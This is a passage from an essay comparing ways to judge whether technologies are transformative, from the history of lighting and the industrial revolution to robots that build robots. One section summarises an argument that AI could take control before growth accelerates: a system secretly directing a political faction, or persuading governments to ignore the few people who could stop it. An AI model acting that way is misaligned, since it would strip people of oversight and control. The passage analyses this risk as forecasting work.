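New products pose another problem because they have no old price. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, explain that the official American price index often adds a new product many years after it goes on sale, so it misses much of the fall in its price. They illustrate the effect by imagining someone with $1,000 to spend from the retailer Sears's mail-order catalogues of 1893 and 1993. This person might want some steak at 1893 prices, but would need the later catalogue to buy a video recorder. According to official figures, prices rose more than tenfold over the century. Bresnahan and Gordon expect most people to say that they would need only three, five or seven times as much money to live as well in 1993 as in 1893. If the true figure is five, real incomes grew twice as much as a tenfold price rise would imply.

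In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus tested the official approach by comparing a conventional price index with the price of light, a service that people have always wanted. The two can differ greatly. When the family in the earlier example switches to efficient lamps, the running cost of its light falls by 90% even if the price of electricity stays the same.

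Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figures for lighting efficiency. A lumen is a unit of light output, and an ordinary 60-watt bulb produces about 860.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
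| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

He also worked out how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what that 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes. In the Palaeolithic it took 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. Around the time of the American Revolution, enough candles cost about five hours' wages, according to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014). By 1992 an American with a fluorescent bulb could earn that much light in less than a second, at least 18,000 times faster than with candles. Better lamps account for a factor of about 700, and the rest came from higher wages and cheaper energy.

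Nordhaus concluded that conventional indexes had understated growth in the output of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the 19th century. But light is only one service. Equitable Growth cites work by Jeff Tsao and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, who find that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of its output on light for 300 years. If light is weighted by that share, correcting its output by a factor of 1,000 would raise total output today by only about 5%. If light is valued at its old prices instead, the same correction would raise total output about eightfold.

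The history of light therefore can't show on its own that official figures greatly understate overall growth. The figures for other goods would need similar errors, and light may be an extreme case. Bresnahan and Gordon note that raw foodstuffs have hardly changed. But they also argue that the benefit of light goes well beyond the money saved on oil and candles. Cheap light lets people read, meet and work in the evening, which effectively adds hours to the day. A spending share of 0.72% is a poor measure of this gain in capacity.

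### When new goods slow growth

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that growth figures could mislead even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once performances are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People are better off because they have music as well as the same food they would have had anyway. But output growth falls below 5%, because it is now an average of 5% and 1%. As food becomes abundant, people value additional food less and spend a larger share of their money on music, so growth falls towards 1%.

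If the quartets later disbanded, output would fall even further. Recorded output would then be lower than if the quartets had never formed, even though people would have exactly the same food. Real output therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it can now produce.

This problem would disappear if everyone had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions at every level of income. But a starving person spends nearly all their money on food, while a billionaire spends almost none of theirs on it. Surveys can't remove the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' GDP-B project asks people how much money they would want to give up products such as free software. Trammell accepts that perfect surveys of this kind could solve the usual problem with new goods, that a product may be worth far more to people than they pay for it. But even perfect surveys wouldn't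 stop slow-growing goods from lowering the average.

The standard view is that advanced AI would raise growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed models in which machines take over production and research, and found that the literature as a whole supported this view. Trammell still takes the argument seriously. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why robots with a long supply chain couldn't multiply faster. He also cites Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who argue that a population of superintelligent robots could probably reach such rates before running short of natural resources.

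But machines that can make everything may also make new kinds of things. Suppose the supply of every old good doubles each year, but people have so little use for more of them that they spend only 1% of their money on old goods. They spend the other 99% on new goods, whose supply grows by 1% a year. Weighted by spending, output then grows by 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 2%. Growth is slow in this example even though machines do every job, including the new ones, whereas economists often expect slow growth because some jobs will resist automation.

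New goods can also raise growth by growing faster than old ones, as semiconductors did. Trammell gives two reasons to expect new goods to grow more slowly instead. A longer list of goods spreads researchers more thinly, and producers of a new good gain experience slowly because they start with small quantities. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be, so the effect of full automation on measured growth is ambiguous.

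His forecast reflects this. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", will prevent growth from ever rising to more than ten times today's rate. If nothing does, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth will still peak at or below that level. Overall, he gives even odds that growth will never exceed that level. Cotra's threshold would then be hard to meet, even though in some of these futures machines could do everything people do.

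The historical record can't easily settle whether output can stand in for capacity. Trammell agrees that people in countries with higher output generally live better, and that living standards and output have risen together over the long run. Both would also be true in a world where inventing more kinds of goods always made people better off and always slowed growth. Comparing actual countries and centuries therefore doesn't show how output would differ between two possible futures.

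### Control before growth

Kokotajlo accepts that AI may eventually speed up growth but argues that the most important change could come earlier. He wants to predict the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Higher output and loss of control would each follow from certain AI abilities after a delay. Unless the abilities and delays in the two cases are closely related, there is no reason to expect both effects at the same time.

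He gives several reasons why control might go first:

- To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are. A single system that secretly directs a political faction could be worth running at a cost of a million dollars a day.
- Faster growth requires new products, factories and robots. A political takeover might need far less equipment and time.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the wider economy.
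- A dangerous system might only have to persuade governments to ignore the few people who could stop it.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output still seemed to be following its old trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and growth in world output really picked up around 1850. In his view, it was fairly clear by 1700 that Europeans would dominate much of the world, and other peoples could do little to change that.

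He also applies the precedent to Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Even in a slow takeoff, there might be a period when control had already shifted while the growth figures still looked normal.

One reply is to look at the leading countries instead of the whole world. England grew unusually fast before 1700. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, or 0.39% a year, more than twice the world's rate. Population is only a rough guide to output, but population growth accounted for much of economic growth at the time.

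This reply works better for Britain than for Spain. Maddison estimates that Spain's population grew by only 0.13% a year over the same two centuries, even though Spain had conquered much of the Americas. Someone watching for fast growth at home would have missed one of the largest empires of the age. National figures would probably give earlier warning than world figures, but they would not reliably show who was gaining control.

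Kokotajlo grants that his arguments aren't conclusive, and that control and growth could change together or growth could change first. He also says that colonialism is an imperfect analogy. It does show that a lasting shift of power can happen before world growth speeds up, which is all his argument requires, but not how likely the same order is with AI.

### What could replace output?

Defenders of economic output can argue that it responds to many capacities at once. A better engine, a cheaper computer or a reliable court can raise it, and nobody has to decide in advance which will matter. More specific measures are often harder to apply, as researchers found when they tried to build one for AI.

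In a report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy considers measuring takeoff by the time economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. This would be easy to measure, but bottlenecks might delay growth long after AI had become extremely capable. The report instead uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The median forecast is that going from 20% of tasks to 100% will take about three years.

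That share is closer to a measure of capacity, because it includes tasks that AI could take over even if nobody has yet let it. But the report concedes that the share would be hard to measure, and that the list of tasks changes as people invent new ones. The weights also bring back the problem of old prices. A task that made up a large part of the economy in 2020 keeps its weight even if automation makes it almost free and people turn to other work.

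*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep powerful AI out of housing and medicine, so that it makes few people richer. A commenter asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of people employed as typists is an obvious candidate. Simpler measures like this can answer narrower questions, but the number of typists would be useless for judging a vaccine.

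Trammell likewise doesn't expect any single measure to replace output. He suggests energy use as a measure of how fast a civilisation consumes the resources within its reach. He would measure changes in how well people live by combining interest rates with the value people place on reducing their risk of death. He thinks output growth may still be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending roughly follows their attention.

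None of these would directly measure a loss of control. Kokotajlo proposes judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including whether smaller failures give warning, whether many people take the danger seriously, and whether several groups have advanced AI. He admits that he has no precise test for these conditions, but he would rather refine a vague definition of what matters than use an exact measure of something else. His approach is sensible for someone trying to avoid a disaster, but it is less useful to two forecasters who want to settle a bet, because they can both check whether output has doubled in four years.

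## Which past technologies count as transformative under each measure?

The table below compares the measures by applying them all to old technologies, whose effects people have had time to study. It uses the working test with a factor of ten and a period of a century, counted from when a technology came into use. "Later" means the technology passes only over a longer period, and "disputed" means the verdict depends on some other choice. For operations, each technology is compared within its own kind, so printing is compared with other ways of storing bits and the telegraph with other ways of sending them. Time means the hours of work or waiting that a task takes.

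| Technology | Energy use | Operations | Time | Coordination | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Later | No data | No data | Later | Disputed |
| Writing | No | No data | No data | Probably, but no data | No |
| Printing | No | Disputed | Disputed | No data | No |
| Telegraph | No | Yes | Disputed | No data | No |
| Steam power | Later | No | Disputed | No data | Later |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No data | No |
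| Electronic computer | No | Yes | Yes | No data | Disputed |

The coordination column is nearly empty because nobody has scored societies on it for long enough. The state capacity scores described earlier only begin in 1960. City sizes go back much further, but by that measure farming counts as transformative only thousands of years after the first farms, when large cities appeared. Writing probably helped cities grow, but it emerged at about the same time as some of the first cities, so we can't tell from their size how much it helped.

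Writing doesn't count as transformative under the energy measure. According to Gurses, humanity's power grew eightfold between 3200 BCE, around when writing began, and 1 CE. The estimates don't show the trend before writing, but if that trend was level or rising, humanity's power can't have reached ten times the trend in this period.

Measured by energy, steam takes more than a century to count as transformative. On Gurses's figures, the world's power in 1900 was only 1.9 times what it would have been if the 1455–1795 growth trend had continued. By 2025 it was about 17 times that trend. Steam doesn't account for all of this increase, because cars and aircraft burn oil without it, but coal and nuclear power stations still use steam to drive their generators.

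Steam did little for operations. Even in printing, a hand-cranked press of 1873 used less energy per bit than the steam presses of its day. Measured by time, steam's effect depends on the task. The 370-fold saving in cotton spinning mentioned earlier came from machines that ran on steam or water. For Atlantic crossings, however, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* finds only two jumps in speed worth more than a century of earlier progress, and neither came from steam. The first was Columbus's second voyage and the other was the first non-stop flight.

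Whether the computer counts as transformative under the output measure depends on whether output is valued at old or new prices. In the earlier example, a 1,000-fold rise in computing raised total output 51-fold at old prices and by 5% at new ones.

### Printing and the telegraph

Gurses estimates how much energy people have used to store or send one bit. For scribes and telegraph operators, he counts the energy their bodies used while they worked.

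| | Energy per bit at the start | Energy per bit at the end | Fall in energy per bit | Rise in humanity's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a bit, 793 to 1929 | 29 J | 0.0042 J | 3.8 orders of magnitude | 1.4 orders of magnitude |
| Sending a bit, 1795 to 1860 | 1,700 J | 8.8 J | 2.3 orders of magnitude | 0.2 orders of magnitude |

Printing and the telegraph both pass on information, and both barely register on measures of energy use. Those measures count all the food, firewood and coal that people used, so presses and telegraph lines can account for very little of the rise.

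Measured by operations, Gutenberg's press of the 1450s counts as transformative compared with European scribes, but not compared with Chinese woodblock printing, the best technique in the world at the time. The press used 0.22 joules to store a bit, about 1/130 of what a scribe needed in 793. Chinese printers using carved woodblocks needed 0.97 joules by 950, only 4.4 times as much as the press.

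Several of these early figures are stand-ins. For Gutenberg's press, Gurses uses the speed set for wooden presses in 1573. Even at a tenth of that speed, the press would have outperformed the scribe 13-fold, but it would have done worse than woodblocks. For writing on clay in 3200 BCE, he uses the cost of the scribe of 793, who lived nearly 4,000 years later, so the trend before printing is flat by assumption. He also counts every copy of a page as newly stored information, which suits a newspaper press but not someone writing a single letter.

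On the measure of time, printing counts as transformative if we look at the labour that goes into each copy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites an estimate that this fell by a factor of 341. The number of books made in Western Europe grew more slowly, doubling about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years afterwards. At those rates, production would be 2.6 times the old trend after a century, 6.6 times after two, and ten times only after about 245 years. The labour figure is closer to a measure of capacity because it shows what printers could do, while the number of books also depended on how many people could read and wanted to buy them.

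The early book figures are weak. Historians estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample, with large corrections for gaps, and AI Impacts considers the results far from robust. Estimates of English book prices before 1450 rest on only 32 price quotes.

The telegraph has a stronger case under the operations measure, though the table above overstates the gain from electricity. The 1795 figure is for Claude Chappe's optical telegraph, which passed signals from tower to tower with movable arms. A rival optical system with shutters needed only 270 joules per bit in 1796. The electric printing telegraph of 1860 used 31 times less energy per bit than the shutter system, which is still enough to count as transformative unless energy per bit had been falling quickly before 1795. On an ordinary Morse line of 1860, nearly all the energy came from the bodies of the two operators, so the fall in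 energy per bit mostly reflects how few people an electric line needed.

Whether the transatlantic telegraph counts as transformative when measured by time depends on the size of the message. For a short message, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds that the cable of 1858 brought an advance worth 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the cable of 1866 another worth 1,335 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of data a link carries per second by the distance it covers, and finds no jump worth even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015. That series starts after the first electric telegraphs, and AI Impacts warns that the page contains uncorrected errors. The two results are compatible because a cable could deliver a merchant's ten-word price enquiry in minutes, a huge gain, while a crate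 of books still had to go by ship.

The telegraph and printing both kept their lead for a surprisingly long time. Gurses found that nothing sent a bit with less energy than the telegraphs of the 1870s until a modem of 1967. Early radio, for example, used between 20 and 40,000 joules per bit. Printing kept its lead in storage until a disk drive of 1971, although electronic computers had been far ahead in calculation for years by then.

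### Muehlhauser's six curves

Muehlhauser's charts, mentioned earlier, come from a long study of 2017. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being and empowerment that go back thousands of years, and settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth, from data compiled by the economist Max Roser
- output per head, from a series by Brad DeLong
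- the share of people who escape extreme poverty, from Roser and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina
- energy capture per head, from Ian Morris
- war-making capacity, also from Morris
- the share of people who live in a democracy, from Polity IV, a database of political systems

All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and then rose by about 36. DeLong's figure for annual output per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 until 1800 and reached 6,539 by 2000. A linear scale makes early growth look flatter than it was, but the jump between about 1800 and 1870 also appears on a logarithmic scale.

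Muehlhauser concludes that no other change in recorded history comes close to the one after 1800. He assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused that change, but admits that this could well be wrong. Writing, money and cavalry get a lot of attention in history books, but none of them visibly changes the direction of his curves.

The study can't test all of these inventions because its charts begin in 1000 BCE, after the start of farming and about two thousand years after the invention of writing. Muehlhauser himself names farming as the best candidate for a transition of similar size. Of the technologies in the verdict table, only printing appeared during the long flat stretch.

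Three of the curves are also flat in the early centuries because Muehlhauser drew them that way. He had no continuous data on life expectancy or poverty for most of the period, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians believe. He set democracy to zero before 1800, when Polity IV starts. These guesses are reasonable, but they aren't independent evidence that nothing happened. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) raises a similar concern that errors probably get larger further back in time, so early growth may have been too small to show up in the surviving evidence.

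The two series from Morris are better supported, but they cover only the leading regions of the West and the East, and the locations of these regions change over time. In *Social Development* (2010), the western region lies mostly around the eastern Mediterranean until about 1400 and has reached North America by 2000. Morris stresses that his scores measure a society's ability to get things done, not whether its people are happier.

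Most of the six measures are averages per person or shares of the population, which is the most serious problem for a study of capacity. If an invention lets a country feed twice as many people at the same standard of living, none of these averages or shares has to change.

DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, tries to correct for this with an index of the world's technology:

technology = income per head × √population

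The measure includes population because more people have to share the same land and other resources, so maintaining the old standard of living takes better technology. The square root is a compromise, since each extra person also works. DeLong isn't firmly committed to that exact exponent and describes his results as guesses.

On this index, technology rose almost fivefold between 1000 BCE and 1770, while Muehlhauser's own series for income per head stayed nearly flat. Technology also grew about six times faster in the age of bronze and writing than in the first 5,000 years of farming, though the index can't separate the effect of writing from that of metalworking. The index therefore shows substantial progress before industrialisation, but technology then rose 27-fold between 1870 and 2024, so Muehlhauser's main finding still holds after the correction.

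### Farming in total and per head

Farming is the clearest case where the verdict depends on whether we measure totals or averages. If it multiplies the population by ten and leaves output per head unchanged, DeLong's index rises 3.2-fold and total output rises tenfold. If people become poorer, the average falls even if the total grows. Karnofsky guesses on his blog, Cold Takes, that the quality of life declined noticeably when people took up farming, though he says he could easily change his mind.

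Hanson's doubling times from earlier, 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming, show how much the period matters too.

| Version of the test | Output compared with the hunting trend | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Total output after 100 years | 1.08 times | No |
| Total output after 5,000 years | 45 times | Yes |
| Output per head, any period before industrialisation | Roughly level or lower | No |

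These figures assume that farming societies grew at Hanson's rate from the start. DeLong's index grows much more slowly at first, by about 30% between 8000 and 3000 BCE. If income per head stayed level, total output on his figures would take nearly 8,000 years to reach ten times its old trend.

Farming can count as either a speed-up or a slowdown in growth, depending on which earlier trend it is compared with. DeLong's index grew by 0.002% a year in the 40,000 years before farming and by 0.005% a year in the first 5,000 years after it began. But the index had grown by 0.009% a year between 73,000 and 48,000 BCE, when a very small human population was expanding in Africa.

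The result also depends on the factor chosen. When DeLong divides history into ages, he starts a new one each time technology roughly doubles, but before 1500 he considers using a rise of only about 40%, because he thinks small changes in productivity had more effect on how early societies worked. If he is right, a fixed factor of ten is too strict for the distant past. An adjustable factor would fit the history better, but setting it would require judging beforehand which changes were important, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

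### How sudden was industrialisation?

The largest acceleration in DeLong's index came in 1870, about a century after James Watt improved the steam engine. The index grew by 0.17% a year before 1770, 0.33% a year between 1770 and 1870, and at least 2.1% a year afterwards. By 1870, it was only about 20% higher than it would have been at the pre-1770 growth rate.

Many economic historians have reached a similar conclusion about Britain. The statistics available in the 1950s and 1960s seemed to show output surging from the late 18th century. C. Knick Harley argued in 1982 that these figures gave too much weight to a few fast-growing industries. Cotton output grew by 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. One influential series assumed that industries without data had grown at the average rate of those it covered, which doubled the weight of cotton and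 iron. Using better weights, Harley and Nicholas Crafts later estimated that industrial output grew by 1.5% a year until 1815 and by 3% a year from then until 1841. Crafts now describes the episode as a gradual acceleration.

Steam was even slower to raise productivity. On one estimate, it added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, or less than half a per cent in total. After 1850, when high-pressure engines became efficient enough for factories and railways, it added about 0.4 points a year. Income per head in England, at 2013 prices, rose from about £1,900 in 1750 to £2,300 in 1800 and nearly £5,000 in 1900, far short of a tenfold increase. It has since passed £30,000, so whether the change counts as transformative on this measure depends on the period chosen.

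Some historians dispute the gradual picture. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that the new figures left out industries such as glass and chemicals, missed improvements in quality, and were based on the assumption that services grew no faster than industry. Peter Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported those and imported most other manufactures, yet it exported many others, including pottery and soap. Crafts and Harley answered with a model in which a country with a growing population and limited farmland exports many kinds of goods even without broad technical progress.

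The gradualists seem to be right that average income rose slowly, but this doesn't mean capacity did too, because Britain's population was growing fast. The historian Joel Mokyr reasons that without industrialisation, income per head might have been 20% lower in 1830 than in 1760. For decades, new techniques may have allowed Britain to support more people at the old standard of living, which would barely raise average income.

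Muehlhauser's sharp bend and the gradualists' gentle slope can both be right. On a chart that covers 3,000 years in 30 centimetres, a century takes up one centimetre, so a change that lasted longer than anyone's working life looks abrupt.

The industrial revolution looks almost exactly on trend, rather than like a sudden break, in a rough plot that lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger. AI Impacts explains that if industrialisation was a very unlikely departure from the trend, it suggests that new technologies can sometimes change the world economy by themselves. If it was on trend, growth might have sped up at around that time even without Watt's engine.

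### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons don't count as transformative under any of the five measures in the table, yet within a few years they changed what a state could do to its enemies. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was five million times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, measured since gunpowder. With other plausible trends the jump is still more than 3,000 years, so this result depends less on the choice of trend than most in this section.

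The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly with the two-thirds power, because a large bomb wastes much of its energy on what it has already flattened. A 20,000-ton explosion therefore destroys about 740 times the area of a one-ton explosion, which is still an enormous gain from a single bomb.

The gain mostly disappears when we measure explosive energy per dollar instead of by weight. AI Impacts compares the cost of explosives that release as much energy as a ton of TNT.

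| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about 10,400 |
| Early nuclear bombs, production only | 16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | 111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the United States planned in 2013 | 400 |

The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while those for nuclear bombs include the rest of the weapon, so the comparison makes the early bombs look somewhat too expensive. Some of the weapons planned in 2013 may also have been refurbishments. If the price of TNT hadn't changed, nuclear weapons would have gone from more expensive than TNT to 26 times cheaper, but only after several decades.

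*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* rates the bomb as more transformative because it measures the cost per death. It estimates that the first bombs could compete on cost with ordinary firebombing even with the whole Manhattan Project included, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. Many American officials also thought they were cheap by then, though a later study of their costs concluded that nobody had ever checked.

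AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the cost of explosive power may have changed less than its weight because people care more about cost. They look hard for small savings, so cost improves steadily, while power per kilogram gets less attention and has more room for a sudden jump. But weight decided what an air force could do, and cost per ton doesn't show that nuclear weapons gave it an ability that a general in 1940 could not have bought at any price. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT at five tons a plane would take 4,000 flights, while a nuclear bomb of equal power took one.

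Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity to represent technology in general, which works well for aircraft and chemistry but badly for the nuclear bomb. He argues that a society that can fly bombs round the world in hours can also fly goods and people, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin. Soldiers and civilians use much the same techniques in those fields. But a country that builds a nuclear bomb multiplies its firepower a thousandfold without becoming any more able to grow food or carry freight.

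The bomb added to what a state could do, but it also took away an option. Once both the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals, each could destroy the other within hours, but neither could invade the other and expect to survive. For centuries, great powers had been able to fight each other and recover, and these two no longer could.

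## Which future technologies would count, and does AI count already?

We can't measure the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet, so we assume it works and calculate what it would let people do. The verdicts below on four future technologies are therefore about potential capacity. They use the same factor of ten as for the old technologies, but a period of 20 years from when the technology comes into use, because few forecasts look a century ahead.

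| Prospect | Energy use | Operations | Time | Coordination | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion plants that raise the world's power tenfold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Logic gates at 100 times the thermal limit | No | Yes, narrowly | No | No | Probably not |
| Robots that build robots | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Cheap bargaining and verification | No | No | Disputed | Perhaps, but no data | Probably not |

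### Abundant fusion power

If fusion raised the world's energy use tenfold, its power would rise from 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, and the Kardashev index K from 0.73 to only 0.83. This rise would fail the test even on energy use, which already grows by about 2.3% a year. After 20 years, a tenfold rise would leave the world at 6.3 times its trend. To pass, fusion would have to raise energy use 16-fold, to about ten times the trend.

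Sunlight could also supply that much power. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts. A thirtieth of the land would be enough for a tenfold rise. Binder considers fusion speculative and expects fusion plants to have even longer construction delays than today's nuclear plants.

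More energy would have little effect on the other measures. Potential operations would rise in proportion to power, but data centres use so little of the world's energy that a general shortage can't be limiting computing. A weak local grid can still delay a particular site. The effect on output would also be modest at first. If people spend 10% of their money on energy and it becomes free, they can buy about 11% more of everything else. New uses, such as desalinating seawater on a huge scale, would add to that, but they would have to be enormous to multiply output by ten.

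### Logic near the thermal limit

The more cautious of the targets that Gurses considers is for logic gates to use 100 times the thermal limit for room temperature each time they switch. Gates that met this target could switch about 2,300 times as often as today's for the same electricity.

Whether that 2,300-fold gain passes the test depends on the trend it is compared with. If operations per joule keep doubling every 2.6 years, they will rise about 200-fold in 20 years without any special breakthrough, so the gain is only about 11 times the trend. In the industry's own roadmap, energy per switch only halves in a decade, and the gain would be nearly 600 times that slower trend.

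Judging by the human brain, AI hardware could become much more energy-efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, and assumes that AI hardware achieves 10<sup>12</sup> in practice. On those figures, AI hardware would have to become 50 to 5,000 times more efficient to match the brain.

The gain in output could be very small, because electricity is only part of the cost of computing. Suppose electricity makes up a fifth of that cost, chips and buildings make up the rest, and people spend 5% of their money on computing. Gates that used no energy would make computing 20% cheaper and raise total output by about 1%. If the whole cost of computing fell 2,300-fold instead, output measured with continuously updated weights would rise by 47%, still far less than tenfold.

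### Robots that build robots

A country that doubled its factories today would lack the workers to staff the new ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates what would happen if AI could do all human work, including controlling robots, at a competitive price. He starts with US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with records of their equipment and buildings. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

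Output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take about 20 months. The calculation doesn't depend on any new inventions besides the AI itself. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

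To see what limits this growth, Binder works out each sector's *payback time*, which is how long the sector takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything it uses indirectly through its suppliers. This sets an upper limit on growth:

fastest growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. A fleet of these panels produces enough energy to grow by at most a tenth each day. Since the new panels also supply energy, the fleet could double in about a week, but no faster, even if nothing else limited its growth.

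A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That payback time gives an investor good reason to buy one, but it doesn't show how fast factories could supply such robots.

The next table converts Binder's results for several sectors into days. These results assume that factories run as intensively as in a wartime emergency and that nobody maintains buildings or equipment that only human workers needed, so the fastest doubling takes less time than the yearly figure above.

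| | With today's energy sources | With electricity from solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest doubling of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

Binder concludes that energy production is the tightest limit. This is clear for the solar economy, where a payback time of 572 days would by itself keep the doubling time above 13 months. It is much less clear for today's energy sources, since power generation and machine tools take almost equally long. In that case, no single sector explains the doubling time of seven months. Steelworks need machines, machine makers need steel, and both need power, so the whole loop takes much longer than any one step.

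Free energy would therefore speed up growth only moderately. When Binder removes all energy inputs from the model of today's economy, the fastest doubling time falls from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. This counts against fusion as a transformative technology, even in an economy of tireless robots.

#### Faster solar power

Solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them mainly because manufacturers build them to last about 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months could use flimsier panels. Binder sketches a system of thin plastic films, batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines that only has to last a year. It would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to produce its materials.

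Somebody also has to build the smelters and factories that make it. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are on average, and the less time they have had to repay their own energy. Adding their cost gives

10.4*g* + 154*g*<sup>2</sup> = 1

where *g* is the growth rate per day. The solution is *g* = 0.054, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants lengthen this to 16 days.

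Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and copying a power system is easier than copying a whole economy. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could set a tighter limit because their supply chains are longer. Metals and minerals could also run short, though later. His panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about five times present power. But seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

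#### From possible to likely

Even if growth eventually became fast, it would start gradually. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after suitable AI arrives, and another two years to double again. If it then doubled every year, it would reach ten times its old trend in under eight years, well within the test's 20-year window. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect a gradual start, with AI first directing human workers, then running robot factories, and later using nanotechnology.

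One objection is that some work might resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining tasks. Former drivers won't help much if those tasks need rare skills, such as repairing the machines that make chips.

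Another objection is that economists mostly expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that such forecasts implicitly assume full automation won't happen. He grants that this assumption may be right, but considers it a claim about technology, not economics. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy could grow if it reinvested everything, so it measures potential capacity.

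The verdict on output is disputed because Binder counts physical goods and deliberately doesn't convert them into gross world product. Measured output could grow slowly even while machines multiplied, as the earlier discussion of new goods showed. Physical production is the better guide to military power. If two countries both double their production every year, the one with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as the other.

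Self-building robots wouldn't make groups better at keeping agreements. Binder fears the robots could weaken one existing source of cooperation, because governments that no longer need their people as taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them.

### Cheap bargaining and verification

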